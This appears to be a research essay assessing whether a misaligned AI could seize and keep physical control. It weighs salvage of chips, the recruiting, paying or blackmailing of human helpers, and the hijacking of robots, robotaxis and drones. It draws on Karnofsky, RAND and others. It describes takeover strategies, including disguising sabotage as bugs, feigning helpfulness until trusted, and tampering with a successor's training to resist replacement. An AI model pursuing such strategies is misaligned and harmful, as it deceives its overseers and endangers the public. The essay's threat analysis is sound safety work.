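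The first large gap in the evidence is whether an AI could run that way. The proponent expects future AI to need far less computing power, perhaps one chip or less for each human-level system. The sceptic expects the first systems capable of transforming the world to need much more. Neither pointed to an AI of the required ability that runs on a single chip. If such an AI needed thousands of closely connected chips, collecting them one house at a time would help little.

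The electrical step is more plausible. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a resourceful engineer could probably get one working again with wires and car batteries. The panels can last about 30 years. The proponent also says chips can last for decades, much longer than the five to seven years AI Impacts gives. Keeping them cool and free of dust might help, and having hundreds of millions of spares would help more.

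It is much less clear that the robots could reproduce. The proponent mentions $20,000 teleoperated robots, built by students, that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. These are impressive for the price, but building a working robot out of car parts is a different kind of task. In an earlier discussion of this idea, under *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, one commenter suspected that each generation would be less reliable and less precise than the last, and that the work would wear out the original robot. Another suggested starting with 1,000 factory-made robots, which would protect the AI against a single accident but would not by itself stop the decline in quality.

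Chipmaking is the longest step and has the least support. The proponent argues that human supply chains are complicated because companies optimise them for cost, and that an AI could accept a slower, simpler method. It might draw circuits with electron beams instead of the most advanced light-based machines, and make up for the low speed by running millions of the simpler machines in enormous warehouses. But the AI would still need pure silicon and all the other materials and equipment in a fab. Nobody in the exchange calculated how many robots this would take, how much energy they would use or how long the salvaged chips would have to last. Epoch AI gives an example of how someone might begin to fill such a gap. Armstrong and Sandberg took a published design for self-copying space probes and worked through the physics of using them to colonise the reachable universe.

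An AI that could wait would have little reason to try the risky salvage plan. Each robot people built would improve its chances, and full automation would remove the need to scavenge. But waiting would also be risky, since people might discover its plans or build a rival.

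## The view that AI could take control while it still depends on people

An AI could try to take control before full automation and leave people in their jobs. Kings and dictators have ruled over the people they relied on to grow food and run power stations. Some AI risk researchers think an AI could do the same, in which case it might take control years or decades before it could sustain itself without people.

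Researchers differ about where the AI would get its physical power. Holden Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people could do the physical work, whether or not they knew whom they were working for. On this view, robots would be helpful but not necessary. Researchers at RAND see a separate danger in machines that people already own, because an attacker who controlled the software would not have to recruit anyone.

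### A population of remote workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AIs about as capable as skilled humans could defeat humanity through numbers alone. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he sets aside why they would want to. He also finds plausible the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier scenario, in which a superintelligence could invent new weapons and out-plan everyone.

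There could be so many copies because training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that it takes 10^30 calculations to train the first AI that can do whatever a person can do from a computer, and 10^14 calculations per second to run it. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The company that trained the AI could instead use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money and rent more chips.

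Karnofsky assumes that each copy needs a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Under the central estimate, the same hardware would run about 30 million copies, still far more workers than any company employs. But they would all work remotely, and Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people should worry about that, even though the attackers couldn't physically do anything on Earth themselves.

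People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, and suggests that they would look for an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies might acquire it in their own names, making it hard for the authorities to see anything wrong. Or the AIs might exploit security flaws in a company's own data centre and use its servers for themselves while appearing to work on the company's projects. Once a headquarters was earning money and building weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

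Karnofsky says the situation would be risky even if AIs never operated cars, robots or military drones. He thinks a world that used very little AI could be more dangerous in some ways, because a single escaped AI could copy itself onto plenty of chips with few rivals competing for them.

Hiding a server room seems much easier than hiding an arms industry. A factory that builds military robots needs suppliers, deliveries and a lot of electricity, and Karnofsky doesn't show that an AI could conceal all this for long enough. He calls his scenarios speculative examples, and they assume that AIs across the world cooperate against humans. If the AIs didn't cooperate, people could use the ones they still trusted to look for the headquarters.

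### How an AI might recruit people

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly imagines a powerful AI that has no body but can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions through an ordinary computer.

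Paying people may be the most important of these methods because it requires little persuasion. Most people who mine quartz or repair substations already work for owners they have never met. An AI that controlled a company's email and bank account could employ them on the usual terms and might never give them an order that seemed worth refusing.

Winning people's loyalty is harder. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when OpenAI turned off one of its models, ChatGPT-4o, large numbers of users demanded it back, although the model had only flattered them and had not tried to gather supporters. This is good evidence that people can become attached to an AI, but weaker evidence that they would break the law for one, since these users only asked a company to restore a product they liked.

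Karnofsky also discusses this kind of attachment in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, after he had joined Anthropic. He imagines AIs befriending people and telling them, perhaps honestly, that companies treat AIs unfairly. In this way the AIs might build a political movement whose members would be angry if anyone tried to restrain the AIs.

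But Karnofsky doubts that an AI could talk strangers into doing whatever it wanted. Political campaigns spend heavily to change people's votes and achieve very small effects. He concludes that a million extra minds would speed up a scientific field much more than they would improve persuasion, though he acknowledges he could be wrong. His evidence comes mostly from brief political messages, so it is less relevant to an AI that someone has confided in every day for a year.

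Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Karnofsky and suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". The AI's own inventions would have to replace the rest of the workforce. Like Cotra's small machines that copy themselves, this depends on technology that nobody has built, so its likelihood is very hard to judge.

They might reply that their case doesn't depend on any particular technology. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page on the book's website, they explain that the book's takeover story follows one arbitrary route among many that lead to the same endpoint. That is a reasonable answer to someone who dismisses the whole view because of one implausible detail, but it is less convincing if every route has the same obstacle. For example, if every route required years of uninterrupted chip production, having many routes would not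 make a takeover much more likely.

### A few helpers before a takeover and many workers after it

AI Impacts thinks an AI would have to win over a large workforce. That is a serious problem for an AI that has already taken control, but much less of one for an AI that is still preparing to. During preparation, an AI might need only a few people to sign leases, receive deliveries and keep quiet. The main risk to the AI would be that one of them went to the police.

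After a takeover, the AI would need far more workers, but it would no longer need secrecy or much loyalty. It would need most people to keep going to work, and many would have strong reasons to, because they and their families would depend on the same electricity, food and wages as before. An engineer who shut down a power station to stop the AI might also cut off power to the local hospital.

Cotra notes that an AI could manipulate or coerce people into building, perhaps in secret, the infrastructure that would eventually make it self-sufficient. Its dependence on them would shrink as they worked. She also thinks that an AI that attempted a takeover soon would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, which people could watch for.

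Rulers have also needed people to enforce their orders, and these people can change sides. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues that companies, governments and armies all fail if the people in them leave, and that most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians. A commander with fully automated forces would not face that refusal. Fisher is writing about human leaders who might seize power, but the same reasoning applies to an AI. An AI that relied on human police could lose control as soon as they stopped obeying. If it used armed machines instead, it could keep control while still depending on people for labour.

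Machines could make a takeover easier long before they could replace miners and electricians. A robot that guards the entrance to a mine needs far fewer skills than the people working inside. It would not have to do its job perfectly, as long as the miners believed resisting it was too dangerous.

### RAND's warning about machines already in use

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, such as a corrupt employee. The robot is already inside the home, warehouse or port where it could do harm, and an attacker might be "one software update or hack away" from controlling it. If many robots had the same security flaw, one attacker might be able to use them all.

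The team sorts the possible threats by who is responsible and how severe the effects could be:

| Who uses the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | A mass-casualty attack | None listed |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
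| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |

The table has no row for a misaligned AI acting alone. Elsewhere in the paper, RAND groups such an AI with highly capable adversaries that could coordinate attacks on infrastructure and impede military deployments. This grouping assumes the AI could plan and organise about as well as a state. A less capable AI that got into a few robots would belong much closer to the row for individuals.

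RAND's port scenario is an example of catastrophic damage. The attack would endanger people nearby, disrupt container shipping, damage a significant part of US petroleum refining and distribution, and destroy public trust in robots and the AI that runs them. But the attacker would not have gained control of a government or even of the port. To coerce the country, the attacker would also have to make a credible threat to attack again.

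RAND's worst cases involve robots that combine high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run a very capable AI. The team's projected total is much broader, combining mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. Few if any of those machines could replace a failed pump in a data centre, so the total is a much better guide to how many could cause disruption than to how many could sustain an AI.

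The paper is mainly a warning about what could happen if robots and AI both keep improving. It acknowledges that experts disagree about when AI will be able to do any intellectual task a person can. It also leaves out robots that hostile states might build for war, so its table covers only part of the possible military danger.

### Hijacked humanoid robots

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents a more extreme scenario, in which hijacked robots lead to a takeover. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. The paper is mostly about how states should compete over AI and deter one another, but one passage describes what might happen if a capable AI escaped human control.

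In that passage, the AI hacks humanoid robots in warehouses, factories and homes. It uses them to spread bioweapons, which leave humanity unable to respond, and then gradually rebuilds infrastructure that it alone controls. The authors say today's humanoid robots are rudimentary but future ones may be far more agile. They also call the scenario a simplified baseline and say other plans might be quicker and rely less on robots.

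Rebuilding would probably be much harder than the passage implies. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an AI could operate across timescales far longer than a human life, but its chips and robots would wear out in the meantime. If the attack also brought down the grid and the factories, the AI would have to restore them while enough of its existing machines still worked.

The scenario is therefore a poor example of an AI taking control while it depends on people. By incapacitating most of humanity, the AI would lose the workers who could keep it running. It would then need to be close to self-sufficient, and Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficiency to take decades. In Karnofsky's version, the machines need to do less because people stay alive and keep working.

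### Human helpers compared with hijacked machines

For an attack that lasts an hour, machines would probably be more dependable than human helpers, who can refuse an order, confess or go to the police. Someone the AI is blackmailing has a particularly good reason to want it caught. A robot can't change its mind, and its software may make it do things its owner would never have agreed to.

Machines become less dependable over longer periods, because a robot that needs frequent charging and repair will need people soon after an AI steals it. Human helpers can usually find their own food and rest, and some may know how to repair a robot.

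Hijacked machines can also expose an AI. A delivery van's owner may see on a map that it has left its route, and someone will probably check on a warehouse robot that stops moving shelves. An AI that hijacks thousands of robots through one flaw might also lose them all at once if their maker still controls the update system and fixes the flaw, whereas human helpers are more likely to defect one at a time.

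People can also do more kinds of work than machines can, such as buying land, talking to a suspicious official and dealing with equipment they have never seen before. They would be especially useful for setting up a headquarters, while vehicles and drones would be more useful for defending it.

An AI would probably want both human helpers and machines. The helpers could charge and repair the machines, and the machines could watch the helpers. Cold Takes describes another combination, in which people manufacture large numbers of robots with hidden back doors that let AIs take control later. Some of these people might be allies, but others could be ordinary employees who don't know about the back doors and so have nothing to report. Combining people and machines also creates a risk for the AI, because a helper who repairs the robots knows where they are and can lead the police to them.

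### The day after a surprise attack

Even a successful attack would leave an AI with urgent problems. Its servers would need electricity almost immediately, and backup generators would need more fuel within days. It would have to stop people from cutting its cables or entering its data centres. Cooling equipment would eventually break down, and people or machines would have to repair it.

Processors last for years, so an AI could take control before it had a working chip factory, provided it was confident of getting one before too many of its chips failed. It could also make its electricity supply last longer by cutting off other users, though this might turn the people who ran the power stations against it. The lack of fully automated factories is therefore a weaker obstacle to taking control than to keeping it for decades.

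In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky calls using a bioweapon one of the worst strategies for an AI that is not yet vastly more capable than people, unless the weapon did far more harm than any known pandemic. An attack would make everyone angry and alert while they could still shut the AI off, and it would not give the AI control of the world. Even if people left the AI on, they would trust AI less and put it in charge of fewer things.

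RAND's account of the aftermath of the port attack suggests a similar problem. People would make a massive effort to find out how the attacker got in, and would be much less willing to trust robots in the meantime. An AI that used its access to the machines for a single attack might lose that access for good.

Karnofsky also doubts that cyberattacks on infrastructure would do much damage. He says that in past attacks, staff have generally restarted the equipment by hand within a few hours, and that Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine's infrastructure have been underwhelming. But people planned these attacks, and the systems still had staff who knew how to run them manually. The record is less reassuring for a future in which AI plans the attacks and, as RAND warns, robots have taken over many repair workers' jobs.

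An AI might gain more from threatening an attack than from carrying one out. If it had blocked one port and could convincingly threaten ten others, it might get what it wanted without harming the power stations and staff it depends on. But the threat would only work while the AI kept control of the machines, and after the first attack people would start looking for those machines. To sustain the threat for years, the AI would need either access that nobody could remove or machines that it openly owned and defended.

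### Taking control without an attack

Karnofsky suggests that the best strategy for an AI might be to "do absolutely nothing" against humans. It would be as helpful and honest as possible, and people would put it in charge of more and more. By the time its goals became clear, it might already be writing most software and running most organisations. The physical bottleneck would offer little protection, because the owners would have put the AI in charge of their workers and machines.

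Hendrycks and colleagues explain why people might allow this even if they were worried. Companies that refused to rely on AI would lose business to companies that used it, and armies without it would be at a disadvantage. People would also forget how to do the work themselves. Eventually, switching off the AI would cut off their own livelihoods, much as shutting down a power grid would today.

The physical bottleneck argument is mainly about how much AI depends on people, but in this future people would also depend on AI. Engineers could still stop maintaining the data centres. But if the AI also scheduled food deliveries and ran the hospitals, the engineers might suffer from a shutdown long before the AI ran out of spare parts, so fewer people might be willing to refuse.

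Waiting would be risky for the AI too, because its developer might replace it with a newer model that had different goals. Karnofsky thinks this could give it a deadline. An AI that expected to be retired in six months might try to interfere with its successor's training to make the new model more loyal to it. Karnofsky thinks people should watch for such interference in particular. An attempt could expose the AI while its control of vehicles, factories and weapons was still limited.

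## Whether one command can move many vehicles or drones

Robotaxis would be the easiest vehicles for an AI to command in large groups, because nobody sits at the wheel and one company manages each fleet. But only a few thousand robotaxis operate in the United States. Small drones and cars with driver assistance are far more numerous, though most of them can't do much without a person nearby.

### How many vehicles there are

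Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in more than a dozen US cities. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, citing the news site Semafor, whose sources said Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of the year and 20,000 a year later. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relayed Bloomberg's September estimates for each city, which include more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Bloomberg's minimums for the ten largest city fleets add up to 3,600, so the two counts roughly agree.

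Most of these cars seem to be in working order. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or 51,000 a day. That is about 24 rides per car per day across the roughly 2,100 cars in Bloomberg's estimates for San Francisco and Los Angeles.

Tesla's fleet is harder to judge because the best public count is a Texas register of vehicles permitted to drive themselves. The register listed 42 Tesla vehicles in late May 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026), which warned that registered cars may be in testing or temporarily out of use. On 25 November 2026 it listed 1,556, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* (2026).

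A company can apparently have many more cars registered than in service. Waymo had 1,321 vehicles on the Texas register on 17 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), but Bloomberg's September estimates for Waymo's Texas cities total about 500. Waymo may have put more cars into service between September and November, but some of the registered cars were probably not yet in service.

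The size of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, is less certain. In April 2026, The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported hundreds of vehicles in more than a dozen cities, while ForkLog's *Apollo Go Robotaxi Malfunction Leads to Road Accidents* (2026) reported over 1,000 in Wuhan alone. Baidu (2026) reported about 34 million autonomous kilometres for the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 370,000 a day. With 1,000 cars, each would have to average 370 kilometres a day. That is possible for a taxi that runs around the clock, but high for an electric car that has to stop and charge, so the fleet is probably larger than 1,000.

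Cars that accept software updates from their makers are far more common than robotaxis. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because of problems with its driver-assistance system, and sent the remedy as an over-the-air software update. Many other manufacturers now sell cars that accept updates this way. One company can therefore send new software to hundreds of times more vehicles than it can operate without anyone inside.

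### Who commands a robotaxi

A robotaxi's onboard software drives the car and can keep it safe during a brief loss of connection. The management system assigns passengers, sends cars to charge and distributes new versions of the driving software.

Remote staff help when the car's software needs guidance. Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven US companies about this work, found that remote staff give approvals or clarifications while the onboard system remains responsible for driving. For example, they might tell a car facing a blocked lane whether it can go round. Waymo told the senator that its remote staff do not steer or drive its cars, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some of its US employees can prompt a stopped car to move forward at two miles per hour to get out of a traffic lane, but Waymo said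 they had only done this in training.

This division limits how useful a remote assistance centre would be to a misaligned AI. The AI could give bad advice or none at all, but it would not be steering thousands of cars itself. To make cars ram people or each other, it would probably have to change the driving software, which normally tries to avoid collisions whatever the destination.

Remote staff also can't look after every car at once. In March 2026, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is enough only if most cars need no help most of the time.

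### What a central command can do, and how quickly

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then called them back to depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending the whole fleet new software for handling dead traffic lights, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Stopping, rerouting and reprogramming vehicles are ordinary parts of running a fleet, so an AI that a company trusted with its fleet management system could do all three without breaking in.

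A command to stop or change destination can reach a connected car in seconds, but the car may need several minutes to find somewhere safe to park. New driving software takes longer, because engineers have to write and test it and the cars have to download and install it. Companies usually release an update to a few vehicles first in case it contains a mistake. An AI willing to risk mistakes could skip that step, but it would still need software that worked well enough to achieve its goal.

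A central command also can't fix a car's physical problems. A robotaxi with a flat battery needs a charger, and at most depots a person plugs it in. A passenger can strand a car by leaving a door open. Gioino (2026) mentions in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that Waymo has paid delivery workers to close such doors.

Cars with driver assistance can receive harmful software too, but a person can usually overrule it by braking or taking the wheel. If a manufacturer's update switched off lane-keeping in two million cars, most drivers would notice and steer for themselves. An update that stopped the cars from starting would be harder for drivers to overcome. It would cause trouble across a whole country, though most cars would be stuck in driveways and car parks rather than on motorways.

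The driver's protection is also becoming less reliable. In a few newer cars, the steering wheel sends an electronic signal and has no mechanical link to the road wheels, so the driver can overrule the software only if other software works. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Teslarati reports that Tesla has begun inviting selected customers to buy one for personal use, with the first deliveries planned for December 2026. Privately owned cars could then become as dependent on the maker's software as robotaxis are, but they would be kept at thousands of homes instead of a few depots.

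### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. However, so many cars requested confirmation at once that the requests queued up, and those cars waited in the road for an answer.

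In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. KQED and the county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA, 2026) both described more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. But Gioino puts the San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars at the time, so the 1,500 figure must count stops, with some cars stopping more than once.

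Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers had to move two. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that he phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to come off the road immediately and that Waymo complied, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

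Even this short failure disrupted emergency services. SFCTA says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency workers. A California law now requires operators to connect such calls to a person within 30 seconds.

The quick recovery in December is a poor guide to how long a deliberate blockade would last. The management system still worked and Waymo wanted the cars to move, so nearly all of them left under their own power. Bloomberg's latest figure for Waymo's fleet in the city is more than 1,200 cars. If none of them would move, crews would have to remove about 20 times as many by hand as they did during the power cut. Tow trucks could still do this, but clearing the streets might take days, and the first few hours could be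 deadly if the cars had stopped outside hospitals and fire stations.

### The Baidu outage in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped across Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and the authorities sent traffic officers and Apollo Go staff. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* describes a video in which a police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into traffic and called the police instead.

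In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. About half an hour after his car stopped, he heard a recorded message attributing the stop to a network problem. The car left the main carriageway only after its onboard emergency system responded. According to online videos, other vehicles rear-ended some of the stalled cars, but police reported no injuries.

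The police blamed a suspected system failure, and neither Baidu nor the government had published a fuller explanation by late July. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and the company's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. If he is right, Wuhan is a better example than San Francisco of a single cause stopping a fleet, because its cars may all have stopped when they lost the same connection. In San Francisco, the cars met thousands of dead traffic lights and each asked for help separately.

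Zhu also said that cars in this situation should ideally pull over instead of stopping in a traffic lane. Designers choose how a fleet behaves when it loses contact, and their choice affects security. If cars stop when they lose contact with the central system, the authorities can halt a misbehaving fleet by cutting the connection, but anyone else who breaks the connection can halt the fleet too. If the cars keep driving, a lost connection is less dangerous to passengers, but cutting off the management system may not stop them.

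Baidu lost the use of the Wuhan fleet for much longer than two hours. The city's service closed while officials investigated, and China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits nationwide. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that regulators began granting permits again in July and that hundreds of Baidu's cars had come off Wuhan's streets. Residents began seeing Apollo Go cars again that month, some with safety drivers. This reaction followed an apparent accident that injured nobody, so an AI that stopped a fleet on purpose should expect one at least as strong.

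San Francisco reacted less strongly. Waymo's cars returned to service the next day, and the company has since expanded in the city. People may therefore leave a fleet on the road after a failure if they believe the company's explanation. An AI that caused small disruptions and made them look like bugs might keep its access longer than one that blocked every bridge at once.

### Why drone production overstates the number ready to fly

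Production figures can overstate the size of the drone force relative to robotaxis. Ukrainian officials said the country produced roughly two million drones in 2024 and planned to at least double that in 2025. Most were small, cheap aircraft that carry a camera and an explosive and, like ammunition, are destroyed when they hit their target.

A year's output of drones is much larger than the number in stock at any moment. If an army received two million drones a year and used each one a month after delivery, it would have about 170,000 in stock. Many of those would be in boxes, without charged batteries or explosives, and some would be faulty. Production would matter more to an AI that controlled the factories for a long time than to one that tried to seize an army's drones in a single night.

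Civilian drones usually last longer, but counts of them have similar problems. The US aviation regulator had about 800,000 drones registered in 2025, but a hobbyist can register once and fly several, and some registered drones no longer work. Vermeer and colleagues calculated their total for the world's robots partly from drone and vehicle sales, which can include machines that no longer work.

### How people control drones

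Most small attack drones have one pilot each. The pilot watches video from the drone's camera and steers by radio, usually from within a few tens of kilometres. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can block the signal, and the enemy can jam it with a stronger one. The radio link often has no internet connection, so an AI elsewhere would need access to equipment near the front to use it.

Some drones trail a thin optical fibre that carries commands and video between the drone and the pilot's control station, so there is no radio signal to jam. The fibre also ties each drone to one station. It limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it makes remote hijacking harder because an attacker would have to get into the pilot's equipment first.

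Onboard autonomy reduces the need for a communications link. A drone can follow a planned route by satellite navigation, or lock on to a target that a pilot has chosen and steer itself for the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the signal. More autonomy would let one person supervise more drones, but it can also make drones harder to redirect. If a drone no longer accepts commands after launch, an AI trying to control it must have gained access to its software beforehand.

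Armies connect drones to wider networks mainly so that commanders can watch their video. This doesn't necessarily let headquarters fly the drones. An AI with access to thousands of video feeds would have a great deal of information about a battle and might tell pilots where to attack, but the pilots would still be flying the drones.

One computer can fly many drones when people have built the system for that purpose. In 2024, a single computer controlled more than 10,000 drones in a light show in Shenzhen. The drones followed planned paths in clear airspace, and people had charged them and set them out beforehand. The show is good evidence that such coordination is possible, but not that anyone could take command of 10,000 drones belonging to different owners.

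Some drone makers can also ground aircraft they have already sold. In 2017, the Chinese manufacturer DJI told owners of its Spark drone that the aircraft would not take off after 1 September unless they installed a safety update. Grounding a popular model could disrupt farms, film crews and emergency services that rely on it. Launching all those drones would be harder, because most would be switched off and packed away.

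### Launching, arming and recharging

Before an attack drone can take off, somebody has to bring it within range, fit a charged battery, attach the explosive and place it where it has a clear path into the air. Small drones typically fly for less than an hour, and many for less than 30 minutes. To keep flying them, a crew needs a supply of batteries, a generator, spare propellers and more drones, as well as food, sleep and a way to avoid being found.

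People can do much of the setup for a drone attack in advance. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones that its agents had smuggled close to the runways in lorries. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and as many operators, and took about a year and a half to prepare. Nobody had to stand beside the lorries when the drones took off. An AI could try something similar with human helpers, who might not know what they were transporting. It would need them only until the machines were in place. But such an attack uses up its drones, and repeating it would require preparing again from the start.

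Permanent docks automate more of the routine work of operating drones. A dock is a weatherproof box that opens to release a drone, receives it when it lands and recharges it. Police forces and companies that inspect large sites already use docks, often with an operator in another building. These drones are more like robotaxis than like Ukraine's attack drones, because they return from each flight and take orders through a network. They make up a small share of civilian drones but would be among the most useful to a misaligned AI.

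Suppose a drone can fly for 30 minutes and takes an hour to recharge. Watching one building around the clock would then take three drones and 48 flights a day. With docks, the drones could do this for weeks until something broke. Without docks, a person would have to recharge and launch a drone every half hour.

### What vehicles and drones could be used for

Disruption is the easiest use for both vehicle and drone fleets. About 100 cars obstructed roads across part of Wuhan just by standing still. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also make cars collide, or crash large drones into crowds or vulnerable sites. Those attacks would require much more control than a stop command. The main limit on using robotaxis for disruption is where they operate. They can block roads in San Francisco or Phoenix, but most towns have none.

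Cars are less suited to coercion because they can't defend themselves. An AI might threaten to block a city's ambulances again unless officials met its demands, and it could hold passengers in moving cars for a while. But people can destroy the cars. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, they smashed and burned at least six Waymo cars, and Waymo withdrew its service from the area. If people will do this over a political dispute, robotaxis blocking their streets probably wouldn't intimidate them for long.

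Armed drones are much better than vehicles at frightening people, because they can find someone who is hiding and kill from the air. But a threat that lasts for months needs a steady supply of drones, batteries and explosives, and at present people make, move and load nearly all of them. An AI that used drones to rule would still need those people to obey. If it gained control of an existing army's supply system, the people working in that system might carry on without knowing that their orders now came from the AI.

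Driverless vehicles and drones could do little to sustain an AI without people. Drones can inspect power lines and deliver small parts, and a robotaxi can take a technician to a substation. These jobs would be useful to an AI that still had human workers. A driverless lorry could bring spare parts to a data centre, but somebody would have to unload and fit them.

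## Whether robots can do general physical work

General physical work, such as unloading a lorry or fitting a spare part, varies from day to day and takes place in settings that haven't been prepared for machines. People still do nearly all of it. Factories have millions of robots, but most repeat one narrow task. Humanoid robots are meant to be more flexible. Manufacturers shipped tens of thousands of them in 2026, but most went to shows, research projects and reception areas.

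### Five million factory robots

Factories had a record five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a summary of its World Robotics 2026 report. That was 9% more than the year before and over twice as many as seven years earlier. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, puts installations in 2025 at 603,000, up 11%, with 354,000 of them (59%) in China. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, though its forecasts may be somewhat optimistic because its members include robot makers.

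Three industries bought 72% of China's new robots: electronics (96,400 robots), car making (78,900), and metal and machinery (78,700). All three make large numbers of nearly identical things, which suits a machine that repeats one movement precisely.

A typical factory robot is an arm bolted to the floor. Engineers attach a tool, such as a welding gun, program a path for it and build a fixture that holds every part in the same position. A conveyor or a worker brings the parts. The arm can then weld car bodies for years, more consistently than a person could. But if someone places a part ten centimetres to the left, an arm without cameras will weld in the wrong place. Cameras and better software let some arms adjust to such changes, but the arms still can't fetch more parts from a storeroom.

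An AI that controlled factory robot arms could give one a new program, but the new job would have to be within the arm's reach, suit its tool and use parts that someone supplied. The AI could much more easily spoil the arm's existing work, for example by making welds slightly too weak. Factory arms could also help to sustain an AI, since they build electronics and other robots, but only while people kept supplying them with parts and repairing them.

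Warehouse robots overcome one of these limits because they can move around. In many of Amazon's warehouses, low wheeled robots slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker, who takes out the item a customer has ordered. Central software decides which robot fetches which shelves, plans the routes and prevents collisions. An AI that controlled this software could halt a warehouse in seconds. It could not use the robots outside the building, because they have no hands to open doors and need smooth floors and a map or markers for the place where they work.

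### Who makes humanoid robots, and who uses them

Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots. CGTN (2026) reported the consultancy Omdia's figures for each maker's 2025 shipments, and Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, which total more than 16,000 robots, in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The article gives each maker's share, so the robot counts in the last column are approximate.

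| Maker | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgiBot | over 5,100 | 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | over 7,000 | about 4,200 |
| UBTech | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 3,200 |
| Galbot | not listed | over 1,100 | about 800 |
| Booster Robotics | not listed | outside the top five | about 850 |
| Leju Robotics | 150 to 500 | 650 | outside the top five |
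| Figure, Agility and Tesla (US) | 150 to 500 each | outside the top five | outside the top five |

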